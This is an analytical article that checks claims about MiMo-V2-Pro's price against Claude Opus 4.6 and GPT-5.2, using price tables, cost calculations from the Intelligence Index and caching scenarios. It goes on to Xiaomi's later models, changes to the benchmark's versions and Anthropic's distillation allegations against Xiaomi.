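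## Whether it cost a sixth or a seventh as much

Running the Intelligence Index on MiMo-V2-Pro cost about a seventh as much as running it on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. This is the best support for VentureBeat's claim, but the ratio varies considerably with the type of work. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.6 was between 5 and 8.3 times as expensive as MiMo-V2-Pro, and GPT-5.2 was between 1.75 and 4.7 times as expensive. In a long agent session that reuses most of its input, Claude Opus 4.6 costs about five times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro, and GPT-5.2 about twice as much.

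### List prices in March 2026

Xiaomi published its prices in a table next to Anthropic's. The GPT-5.2 prices come from the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Price per million tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro, up to 256K | MiMo-V2-Pro, 256K to 1M | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $1.75 |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $25.00 | $14.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.175 |
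| Input written to the cache | "temporarily free" | "temporarily free" | $6.25 | no separate price |

Without caching, the price ratio depends only on how much text goes in for each token that comes out. If a job uses *r* input tokens per output token, Claude Opus 4.6 costs this many times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro:

(5*r* + 25) ÷ (*r* + 3)

The result is 7 when *r* is 2 and 6 when *r* is 7, so "a sixth or a seventh" is accurate for Claude Opus 4.6 on jobs that take in two to seven times as much text as they produce. The saving grows as output makes up a larger share of the text.

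The same formula for GPT-5.2 is (1.75*r* + 14) ÷ (*r* + 3), which never exceeds 4.7, whatever the mix of input and output. At list prices, GPT-5.2 could cost six times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro only if it used more tokens for the same work.

### Where the fractions came from

VentureBeat added each model's input and output prices, which gave $4 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $30 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $15.75 for GPT-5.2. Comparing these totals assumes that a job has equal amounts of input and output. Claude Opus 4.6 comes out 7.5 times as expensive as MiMo-V2-Pro, but GPT-5.2 only 3.9 times, so the totals don't support extending the claim of a sixth or a seventh to OpenAI's prices.

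VentureBeat's fraction more likely came from the cost to run the index, where the ratios are 7.1 and 6.6. The article quotes those costs, then describes the model as costing roughly a seventh as much as its Western rivals. But it also limits the claim to requests under 256,000 tokens, a condition from Xiaomi's price list, so the article seems to mix two measures.

Xiaomi claimed a smaller saving, saying that MiMo-V2-Pro cost one-fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3 for input and $15 for output. That is correct for Opus input and Sonnet output. The saving was larger than claimed on Opus output and smaller on Sonnet input, where MiMo-V2-Pro cost a third as much.

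In March, Artificial Analysis averaged prices using its own mix of three parts input to one part output. It now uses seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. Per million tokens, this gives $3.85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $0.64 for MiMo-V2-Pro and $1.87 for GPT-5.2, the last of which is the figure in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2*.

| How many times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
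|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.0 | 1.75 |
| Output | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Input and output prices added | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Three parts input, one part output | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Input read from the cache | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Seven parts cached input, two new, one output | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| New input, requests above 256K | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Output, requests above 256K | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost to run the index | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Agent session with mostly cached input | 4.8 | 1.9 |

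Only the cost to run the index puts both rivals near six or seven times the price.

### Requests above 256,000 tokens

Xiaomi charged double its usual rates for requests above 256,000 tokens, while Anthropic had just removed a similar surcharge. Dubach reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used to cost $10 and $37.50 for prompts above 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000.

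On 13 March, five days before MiMo-V2-Pro's launch, the blogger Willison (2026) noted in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that Anthropic had dropped its surcharge for long prompts. The change surprised Willison because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both cost more for long prompts. It also reduced MiMo-V2-Pro's price advantage. With the surcharge, Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost 5 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro for long input and 6.25 times as much for the output. Without it, the ratios were 2.5 and 4.2.

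GPT-5.2's price per token was the same at every length, so above 256,000 tokens its input was slightly cheaper than MiMo-V2-Pro's. But its context window held only 400,000 tokens, so it could not process texts longer than that.

MiMo-V2-Pro was also a poor choice for very long texts. Xiaomi later published results from a test in which a model has to trace connections through a large network described in text. MiMo-V2-Pro's score fell rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens and reached zero at one million. Customers were paying double at the lengths where the model was least reliable. Anthropic reported 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at one million tokens, though on a different long-text test.

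### Splitting the cost to run the index

Artificial Analysis put the cost of running the index at $348 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2. It calculates these costs by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used, leaving out repeat runs of the same test, according to its *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

The published figures are enough to estimate how much of each gap comes from price and how much from token use. MiMo-V2-Pro's 77 million output tokens cost $231 at $3 per million. The remaining $117 must be for input, or about 117 million tokens at $1 per million.

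- **At Claude Opus 4.6's prices,** the same tokens would have cost about $2,510, almost exactly what Claude Opus 4.6 did cost. The list price therefore explains the whole gap.
- **At GPT-5.2's prices,** they would have cost about $1,283, or 3.7 times as much as on MiMo-V2-Pro. GPT-5.2 actually cost 1.8 times that amount, because it used more tokens. The two factors multiply to 6.6.

Artificial Analysis also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used 58 million output tokens and GPT-5.2 used 130 million, so the same calculation can be repeated for both.

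| | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 77 million | 58 million | 130 million |
| Cost of output | $231 | $1,450 | $1,820 |
| Remaining cost, for input | $117 | $1,036 | $484 |
| Input tokens (inferred) | 117 million | 207 million | 277 million |
| **Total** | **$348** | **$2,486** | **$2,304** |

Claude Opus 4.6 used a quarter fewer output tokens than MiMo-V2-Pro and about 77% more input tokens, and at Anthropic's prices the two differences happen to cancel out. The cost gap would probably be smaller than the index shows for a job with little input, such as answering short questions, because Claude Opus 4.6 writes shorter answers.

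Most of the extra input probably came from agent tasks. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on GDPval-AA alone, or roughly 730,000 per task. That fits within the inferred total of 265 million for all ten tests. GPT-5.2 used far more tokens on GDPval-AA, which also agrees with the table. Claude Opus 4.6 also checks its documents as images, which adds input that MiMo-V2-Pro never has.

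Dataconomy lists 160 million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 on the index, but at $25 per million those would cost $4,000, so they can't be the tokens behind the reported total of $2,486. Artificial Analysis probably changed how it counts tokens in the meantime. The median for reasoning models in this price range rose from 13 million tokens on 26 March to 30 million on 10 April, more than a few new models would cause. The 77 million for MiMo-V2-Pro dates from before that rise, so 58 million is the right figure to compare it with.

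### GPT-5.2's effort setting

GPT-5.2's ratio of 6.6 depends heavily on its reasoning effort, because the "xhigh" setting produces so much output. The default in OpenAI's API is "none", so developers who never change the setting get no reasoning. They would pay much less but get much worse answers on hard tasks.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it said the model's token efficiency more than made up for its higher price on several agent tests, apparently compared with the cheaper GPT-5.1. At "xhigh", GPT-5.2 was the least efficient of the three models here. It produced more than twice as much output as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored two points lower.

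### How caching changes the index costs

In the March figures, all input is charged at the full price. Artificial Analysis warned of this when it published the cost for Claude Opus 4.6. It began counting cached input in the June 2026 version of its index, too late to affect the MiMo-V2-Pro comparison.

Caching would have lowered all three bills. If 80% of each model's input had come from the cache, MiMo-V2-Pro would have cost about $273, Claude Opus 4.6 about $1,790 and GPT-5.2 about $1,960. Claude Opus 4.6 would then have cost 6.6 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro and GPT-5.2 7.2 times as much, roughly the reverse of the published ratios. The 80% is an assumption, but "a sixth or a seventh" is about right on the index with or without caching, because output makes up most of the cost and MiMo-V2-Pro's price advantage was largest on output.

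### An agent session with mostly cached input

Caching matters more in agent sessions, where most of the input is text the model has already processed. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 costs 25% more than normal input, and reading it back costs 90% less. Sending the same text twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal input price with caching and twice that price without it. Each reading renews the storage for another five minutes.

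OpenAI also takes 90% off cached input, but Xiaomi took off only 80%. As a result, for cached input, Claude Opus 4.6 was only 2.5 times as expensive as MiMo-V2-Pro, and GPT-5.2 was slightly cheaper than MiMo-V2-Pro.

Consider an agent that works in 19 steps, each of which adds about 10,500 tokens to its record. By the end, the record is 200,000 tokens long, still within Xiaomi's lower price tier. Over the whole session, the agent sends 0.2 million new tokens and resends 1.8 million old ones. If it also produces 50,000 tokens of output, the session costs:

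| | Tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1.8 million | $0.36 | $0.90 | $0.32 |
| New input | 0.2 million | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.35 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.15 | $1.25 | $0.70 |
| **Total** | | **$0.71** | **$3.40** | **$1.37** |
| Times MiMo-V2-Pro's cost | | | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The Claude Opus 4.6 total uses the five-minute storage price for new input because the agent will need that input again at the next step. An agent that waits more than five minutes between steps, for example to run a slow program, may need the one-hour storage at $10 per million tokens, which would raise the total to $4.15 and the ratio to 5.8.

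More reasoning also widens the gap. With 200,000 tokens of output instead of 50,000, Claude Opus 4.6 would cost 6.2 times as much as MiMo-V2-Pro and GPT-5.2 three times as much.

Longer sessions narrow the price gap. If the agent works for twice as many steps at the same pace, its record reaches 400,000 tokens and Xiaomi's double rates apply from the 25th step. The session then costs $3.34 on MiMo-V2-Pro and 2.6 times as much, $8.70, on Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 would run out of context before the end, but its bill up to that point would be about the same as MiMo-V2-Pro's. Developers could prevent most of this narrowing by having the agent shorten its record before it reaches 256,000 tokens, though the agent might lose details it needs later.

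These examples assume that all three models use the same number of tokens, which the index results make doubtful, especially for GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". Even so, they show that the advertised saving is too high for the long agent sessions that Xiaomi designed MiMo-V2-Pro for. It was still much cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, but only modestly cheaper than GPT-5.2, and that difference could disappear.

### Cheaper models with similar scores

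MiMo-V2-Pro was not unusual in costing far less than Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5, an open-weights model, had come out five weeks earlier at $1 for input and $3.20 for output. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* described it as about five times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 for input and nearly eight times cheaper for output.

| Model | Input | Output | Index score | Output tokens on the index | Cost to run the index |
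|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 50 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | 47 | 89 million | above $267 (inferred) |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **$1.00** | **$3.00** | **49** | **77 million** | **$348** |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | 50 | 110 million | $547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 49 | 29 million | about $1,450 (estimated) |

MiMo-V2-Pro's main advantage over GLM-5 was that it used fewer tokens. Their list prices were almost the same, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) put the cost of running the index at about $547, 57% more than for MiMo-V2-Pro. The same calculation as before suggests that GLM-5 needed about 195 million input tokens as well as its 110 million output tokens. GLM-5's open weights let several companies sell access to it, and one, DeepInfra, charged only $0.80 per million input tokens and $2.56 per million output tokens. Even at those prices,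 running the index with GLM-5 would have cost about $440.

Kimi K2.5's input price was lower than MiMo-V2-Pro's and its output price was the same, but it produced 16% more output. That output cost $267, so Kimi K2.5 would have cost less in total than MiMo-V2-Pro only if it used fewer than about 135 million input tokens. The two models probably cost about the same to run, and MiMo-V2-Pro scored two points higher.

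MiniMax-M2.7 was a more serious competitor because it scored slightly higher and cost less than half as much per token. If it used as much input as MiMo-V2-Pro, it would have cost as much to run on the index only if it produced about 260 million output tokens, more than three times as many, which is unlikely. On 20 March, Artificial Analysis placed MiMo-V2-Pro on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model offered a higher score for less money. This was probably no longer true by 25 March, when Artificial Analysis published MiniMax-M2.7's score. MiMo-V2-Pro did better on customer support and slightly better on terminal work, so it could still be the better buy for some agents.

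Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful comparison because it had the same index score as MiMo-V2-Pro, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost four points higher. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same list price as Claude Opus 4.6 but produced half as much output, which cost $725. Its input cost has to be estimated. On GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 4.6 used 30–60% more tokens than Claude Opus 4.5. If the same was true of input across the index, Claude Opus 4.5 used between 130 and 160 million input tokens, and its total cost was between $1,370 and $1,520, about four times MiMo-V2-Pro's. Some of the sevenfold cost difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2-Pro therefore comes from the many additional tokens Claude Opus 4.6 used to reach a higher score.

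The price ratio also depends on which American model is used for comparison. VentureBeat's table lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash at $0.50 and $3, slightly cheaper than MiMo-V2-Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro at $2 and $12. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 48 in January, one point less than MiMo-V2-Pro, and its two prices add up to 3.5 times MiMo-V2-Pro's. The one-seventh figure compares MiMo-V2-Pro with the most expensive mainstream models, which many customers were not using.

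### Failed attempts

A lower price per attempt saves less money if the model fails more often. The ClawEval results from Ye and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on roughly 74% to 78% of individual attempts and MiMo-V2-Pro on roughly 64% to 70%. The lower figures assume that each model passed its less reliable tasks once in three attempts, and the higher figures assume twice.

If software can check the result, as in coding jobs with good automatic tests, MiMo-V2-Pro remains cheaper even with three attempts per task. It passed 76.4% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, about the same share as Claude Opus 4.6 passed in one. At the prices of the agent session above, three attempts by MiMo-V2-Pro cost $2.13, compared with $3.40 for one by Claude Opus 4.6.

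The saving can disappear when a professional has to find and fix the mistakes, because that person's time often costs more than the tokens. At the middle of each range, MiMo-V2-Pro saves $2.69 per session but fails about nine percentage points more often. The saving is gone if a failure costs more than about $29 on average ($2.69 ÷ 0.093), which is about half an hour's work for someone paid $60 an hour. The ranges are wide, so the threshold could be anywhere from about $19 to $64, and real tasks will differ from ClawEval's.

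### Speed, token size and temporary prices

MiMo-V2-Pro was the fastest of the three models. In March, Artificial Analysis measured 94 tokens per second on Xiaomi's API. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 49 in April, and GPT-5.2 now produces about 70 at "xhigh". At these speeds, generating all the output for the index one token after another would take Claude Opus 4.6 about 1.4 times as long as MiMo-V2-Pro, even though it wrote fewer tokens, and GPT-5.2 about 2.3 times as long. These ratios are rough because the speeds are from different months and a provider's speed changes with demand. They also leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools.

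Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same text can amount to more billed tokens on one model than on another. Anthropic says its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards produce about 30% more tokens for the same text, so Opus 4.7 cost more to use than Opus 4.6 at the same list price. Xiaomi didn't say in its launch texts how MiMo-V2-Pro compares. The cost to run the index accounts for these differences because it uses each model's own token counts, but list prices and the agent session do not.

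Xiaomi said its free cache writes were temporary, but they made little difference to the bill. The cost of the agent session above was calculated as if Xiaomi charged its normal $1 for new input and nothing extra for storing it. If Xiaomi had later added 25%, as Anthropic does, the session would have cost $0.76 instead of $0.71, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 4.5 times as expensive instead of 4.8. Xiaomi's table could also mean that new text was free whenever the system stored it. The session would then have cost $0.51 and the ratio would have been 6.7, close to VentureBeat's figure. This reading is less likely because nearly all the new input in an agent session goes into the cache, so Xiaomi would have been giving most of it away.

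## Xiaomi's later models, their prices and Anthropic's distillation charge

MiMo-V2-Pro scored four points below Claude Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index in March 2026. Its successor, released a month later, scored one point above Claude Opus 4.6. Xiaomi then cut its prices, and its flagship now costs about a 23rd as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, based on the sum of input and output prices. In September, Anthropic accused Xiaomi of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Most of the activity Anthropic describes came after MiMo-V2-Pro's release, so that activity can't explain the March results.

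### MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026

MiMo-V2.5-Pro went on sale at the same price as the model it replaced, $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and is about the same size. The Standard reported that Xiaomi released the weights in late April under the MIT licence, which lets companies run the model commercially and train it further without asking permission.

Xiaomi's new model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 54 on version 4.0 of the index, the same version on which MiMo-V2-Pro scored 49 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Its one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is too small to show that it was better, but the two were now level on this measure. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 57 at the same list price as Claude Opus 4.6, so Xiaomi had only narrowed its gap with Anthropic's newest flagship from four points to three.

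The March claim that MiMo-V2-Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at a sixth or a seventh of the cost therefore fits MiMo-V2.5-Pro better. It fits less well on coding, where Xiaomi's own chart still showed Claude Opus 4.6 ahead.

According to its Hugging Face page, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 57.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, between GPT-5.2 (55.6%) and GPT-5.4 (57.7%). The companies tested their own models, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

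MiMo-V2.5-Pro improved most clearly on very long texts. On the network-tracing test where MiMo-V2-Pro had scored zero at one million tokens, Xiaomi reported that the newer model scored 0.37 out of 1 at finding the points a given distance away and 0.62 at listing the points that lead to a given one. At half that length, it scored 0.56 and 0.92. The model was still unreliable at one million tokens.

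### The price cut of 27 May

Xiaomi permanently cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 models on 27 May 2026. It advertised reductions of up to 99% and dropped the surcharge for long requests (*MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement*, 2026). Subscribers to its monthly plans got five to eight times as much use for the same fee.

KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, listed the new dollar prices. This table uses MiMo-V2-Pro's prices as the old prices for long requests, on the assumption that Xiaomi carried them over along with the $1 and $3 prices.

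| Price per million tokens | Before, up to 256K | Before, above 256K | Since 27 May | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.435 | 57% or 78% |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0.87 | 71% or 86% |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.0036 | 98% or 99% |

KOCPC reports that prices in yuan fell 99% for cached input and 86% for output, which is correct when measured from the old prices for long requests. Most customers had been paying the lower rates for shorter requests, so they saved somewhat less, though their price for cached input still fell to about 1/56 of what it had been.

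### Xiaomi's technical explanation

Xiaomi attributes the cut to better serving software, which it describes in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*. The explanation depends on the KV cache, the intermediate results that each layer of the model stores for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A layer that attends to the whole text needs these results for every token, while a layer that attends only to the last 128 tokens can discard the older ones.

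In MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers are of the second kind, so the cache for a long text should take up about a seventh of the usual space. Xiaomi didn't get this saving when it opened its API, because SGLang, the open-source serving software it used, stored the full cache for every layer of such models.

Xiaomi rewrote that part of the system:

1. It gave the two kinds of layer separate storage, and the 60 short-range layers now keep only what they need. The servers can hold nearly five times as many cached tokens as before.
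2. With more room, the servers keep a customer's text for longer. An agent that resumes a session hours later is more likely to find its text still in the cache. Xiaomi says that on the main agent frameworks an average of 93% of input now comes from the cache.
3. While the processor works on one layer, the system loads the stored results for the next. Xiaomi says this brings the cost of reading cached text close to zero.

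The company also reports smaller gains. It spread the model's experts across half as many processors, which made the first stage of processing about 40% faster, and it stopped short requests from waiting behind long ones.

MiMo-V2-Pro had almost the same layer arrangement, so its March price probably reflected inefficient serving as well as the cost of the model itself, and Xiaomi could have offered most of the later saving on it too.

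The technical work can't account for the whole price cut. Xiaomi says its gains are marginal for short texts, yet it lowered prices at every length. The timing also points to competition. DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% five days earlier, on 22 May, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). Xiaomi's new price for uncached input was exactly the same as DeepSeek's, $0.435, and it is very unlikely that the two companies' costs led them both to that number.

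The two companies' prices for cached input match too. KOCPC lists DeepSeek's as $0.0145, but that appears to be the price before the cut. Taking off 75% leaves $0.0036, the same as Xiaomi's.

Xiaomi does not publish its running costs, so it is unclear whether it makes money at these prices. In April, Luo Fuli had warned against price wars before companies had found a sustainable business model. Caixin reported that daily use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose 111% after the announcement.

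### MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Claude Opus 5

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 September 2026, again with open weights and at the prices set in May. The new flagship also accepts images, video and speech, which removes one of MiMo-V2-Pro's handicaps in office work. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives it a score of 46 on version 4.3.2 of the index and ranks it first among 114 large open-weights models.

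The lead was narrow, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scoring 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scoring 44, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Among closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 also scored 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, according to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) in VentureBeat.

Xiaomi credits the improvement mainly to reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. The model made about 750,000 attempts in under six days, with sequences averaging more than 100,000 tokens. This training reportedly cost $2.62 million, with slightly more than half spent on producing and grading the attempts and the rest on updating the model.

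Xiaomi claimed that its model matched Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on most agent tests. Actu Alt Plus' *23 fois moins cher que Claude Opus 5* (2026), an article on a French news site, picked out three results from Xiaomi's own table.

| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 34.9 | 49.0 |

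As in March, Xiaomi's model matched Anthropic's on a test where both scored near the maximum, but fell well behind on a harder test of the same type. Claude Opus 5 scored 40% higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

In its announcement, Xiaomi put the leading closed models at 53 on the index, so Claude Opus 5 can't have been more than seven points ahead of Xiaomi's model. Claude Fable was Anthropic's best public model by then, so matching Claude Opus 5 would have been a smaller achievement than matching Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

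### The factor of 23

Actu Alt Plus reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs a 23rd as much as Claude Opus 5. Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's prices as $5 and $25, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. Adding input and output for each model reproduces the figure:

(5 + 25) ÷ (0.435 + 0.87) = 23

VentureBeat used the same method in its March price table and got a ratio of 7.5. The next table repeats that comparison with the September prices, on the assumption that Anthropic charges the same for caching on Claude Opus 5 as it did on Claude Opus 4.6.

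| How many times as much as Xiaomi's model | March: Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2-Pro | September: Claude Opus 5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Output | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| Input and output prices added | 7.5 | 23.0 |
| Three parts input, one part output | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| Seven parts cached input, two new, one output | 6.0 | 21.8 |
| Agent session that reaches 200,000 tokens | 4.8 | 25 |
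| Agent session that reaches 400,000 tokens | 2.6 | 30 |

The factor of 23 is a fair middle figure for the ratio of list prices. Goodtech's "up to thirty times" roughly matches the ratio of output prices alone.

The last two rows show the biggest change. Xiaomi's price advantage used to be smallest in long agent sessions, but the new cache price and the end of the surcharge have reversed that. The shorter session cost $0.71 on MiMo-V2-Pro and costs about $0.14 on MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The price of the longer one has fallen from $3.34 to about $0.29, compared with $8.70 on Claude Opus 5.

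These ratios predate MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi's prices have not changed since May, and Anthropic's list price for its Opus models has stayed at $5 and $25 since Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing MiMo-V2.5-Pro with Claude Opus 4.7 at the end of May would also have given a ratio of 23.

Actual bills depend on how many tokens each model uses. Artificial Analysis put MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost at $0.13 per index task, so the factor of 23 would hold on that index only if Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 per task. If Opus 5 used half as many tokens as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the ratio would be 11 or 12. However, Anthropic's newer models use more tokens, which raises their cost compared with the March figures.

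### Why 46 is not a lower score than 49

Xiaomi's flagship scored 49 on the index in March and 46 in September, but the drop doesn't show that the flagship got worse, because the two scores come from different sets of tests. Artificial Analysis had replaced four of the index's ten tests by September and three more by December, and it revised most of the others.

| What the tests cover | Version 4.0 (March) | Version 4.3.2 (September) | Version 5.0.2 (December) |
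|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GDPval-AA | GDPval-AA v2.1, AA-Briefcase v1.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
| Customer support, then work in business software | τ²-Bench Telecom | AutomationBench-AA | AutomationBench-AA |
| Terminal work | Terminal-Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
| Programming | SciCode | SciCode | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 |
| Reasoning over documents | AA-LCR | AA-LCR v1.1, GDP.pdf | GDP.pdf |
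| Factual knowledge | AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | – | – |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond |
| Research-level physics | CritPt | CritPt | CritPt v2 (hard subset) |

Only three of the March tests survive in the December version, all in revised form: AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt.

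MiMo-V2-Pro's score would have dropped considerably under the changes. By September, Artificial Analysis had removed three of the model's best tests: τ²-Bench Telecom (95%), GPQA Diamond (87%) and IFBench (68.8%). By the weights worked out earlier, those three made up about a fifth of the index but contributed nearly 18 of the model's 49 points. Their replacements are much harder. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, scored 34.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

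Xiaomi's other models show how far a score can move while the model stays the same.

| Model | Score on an earlier version | Score on a later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 66 (version in use in December 2025) | 41 (version 4.0) | −38% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 (version 4.0) | 26 (version 4.3) | −52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 (version 4.3.2) | 30 (version 5.0.2) | −35% |

Scores can't be converted between versions by a fixed formula, because the change depends on which tests a model did well on. Even the order of two models can change. MiMo-V2.5-Pro probably scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on version 4.0, since it scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.6, which seems to have been ahead of Sonnet. On version 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26.

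Comparing scores from the same or similar benchmark versions still shows progress from one Xiaomi model to the next. MiMo-V2.5-Pro beat MiMo-V2-Pro by five points on version 4.0, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro beat MiMo-V2.5-Pro by about 20 points on versions 4.3 and 4.3.2. MiMo-V2-Pro would almost certainly have scored below 26 on the September tests, where MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.

### MiMo-V2-Pro's withdrawal

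Xiaomi sold MiMo-V2-Pro for only about eleven weeks. Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation* gives the dates:

| Model | Requests redirected from | Redirected to | Name stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 30 June 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 14 October 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 21 October 2026 |

Throughout June, Xiaomi routed API requests for MiMo-V2-Pro to MiMo-V2.5-Pro and charged the newer model's lower price. Any test of "MiMo-V2-Pro" run through the API that month therefore measured MiMo-V2.5-Pro. This does not affect the March and April results in this comparison.

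Xiaomi has also removed MiMo-V2.5-Pro from its API, but the model's weights are public, so other companies can still run it and researchers can test it. Xiaomi did not release the weights of MiMo-V2-Pro. Artificial Analysis marks that model as deprecated and has no score for it on the current index.

### Where Xiaomi stood in December 2026

Artificial Analysis gives MiMo-V2.6-Pro 30 points and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash 27 on version 5.0.2 of its index. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the current index in November.

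The 35-point gap isn't directly comparable with the four-point gap in March because the two are on different scales. Harder tests spread out models that easier ones had bunched together near the top. Anthropic had also released stronger models since September, when Xiaomi was seven points behind the leaders. The scores don't show how much the harder tests and the stronger models each contributed to the wider gap. Xiaomi's best model now scores less than half as high as Anthropic's on the same tests, a much weaker position than MiMo-V2-Pro held when it was new.

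MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost per index task has doubled to $0.26, although its list price is unchanged, presumably because the new tests take more work. The model now needs an average of 36 minutes per task. Neither costs per task nor scores are therefore comparable between versions of the index.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash may be the better buy for customers who can wait. It scores three points lower and costs half as much per task, but it takes 62 minutes.

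### What Anthropic alleges

On 10 September 2026, eleven days before the MiMo-V2.6 launch, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of training their own models on Claude's outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains another model on the answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly, on a large scale and without its permission.

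Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the accusations against Xiaomi, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, SenseTime and MiniMax. It gives figures for five of the seven.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
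| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Xiaomi's campaign is the smallest by a wide margin, at about 20,000 exchanges a day. An exchange is a single request and its answer, and an agent makes many requests in one session, so the number of complete sessions was probably much lower. Goodtech misread the exchanges as 400,000 user sessions. Even so, Anthropic says that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected improved a model significantly.

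According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo models, then ran them again through Claude. Many came from people who used MiMo in OpenClaw or OpenCode, another coding tool. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to write both sides of new conversations, tidy up long ones, rebuild the software environments customers had worked in and judge the quality of answers. The resulting data was meant for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

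Anthropic says the material included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. Unlike Moonshot and DeepSeek, Xiaomi is not accused of presenting Claude's answers to customers as its own model's output.

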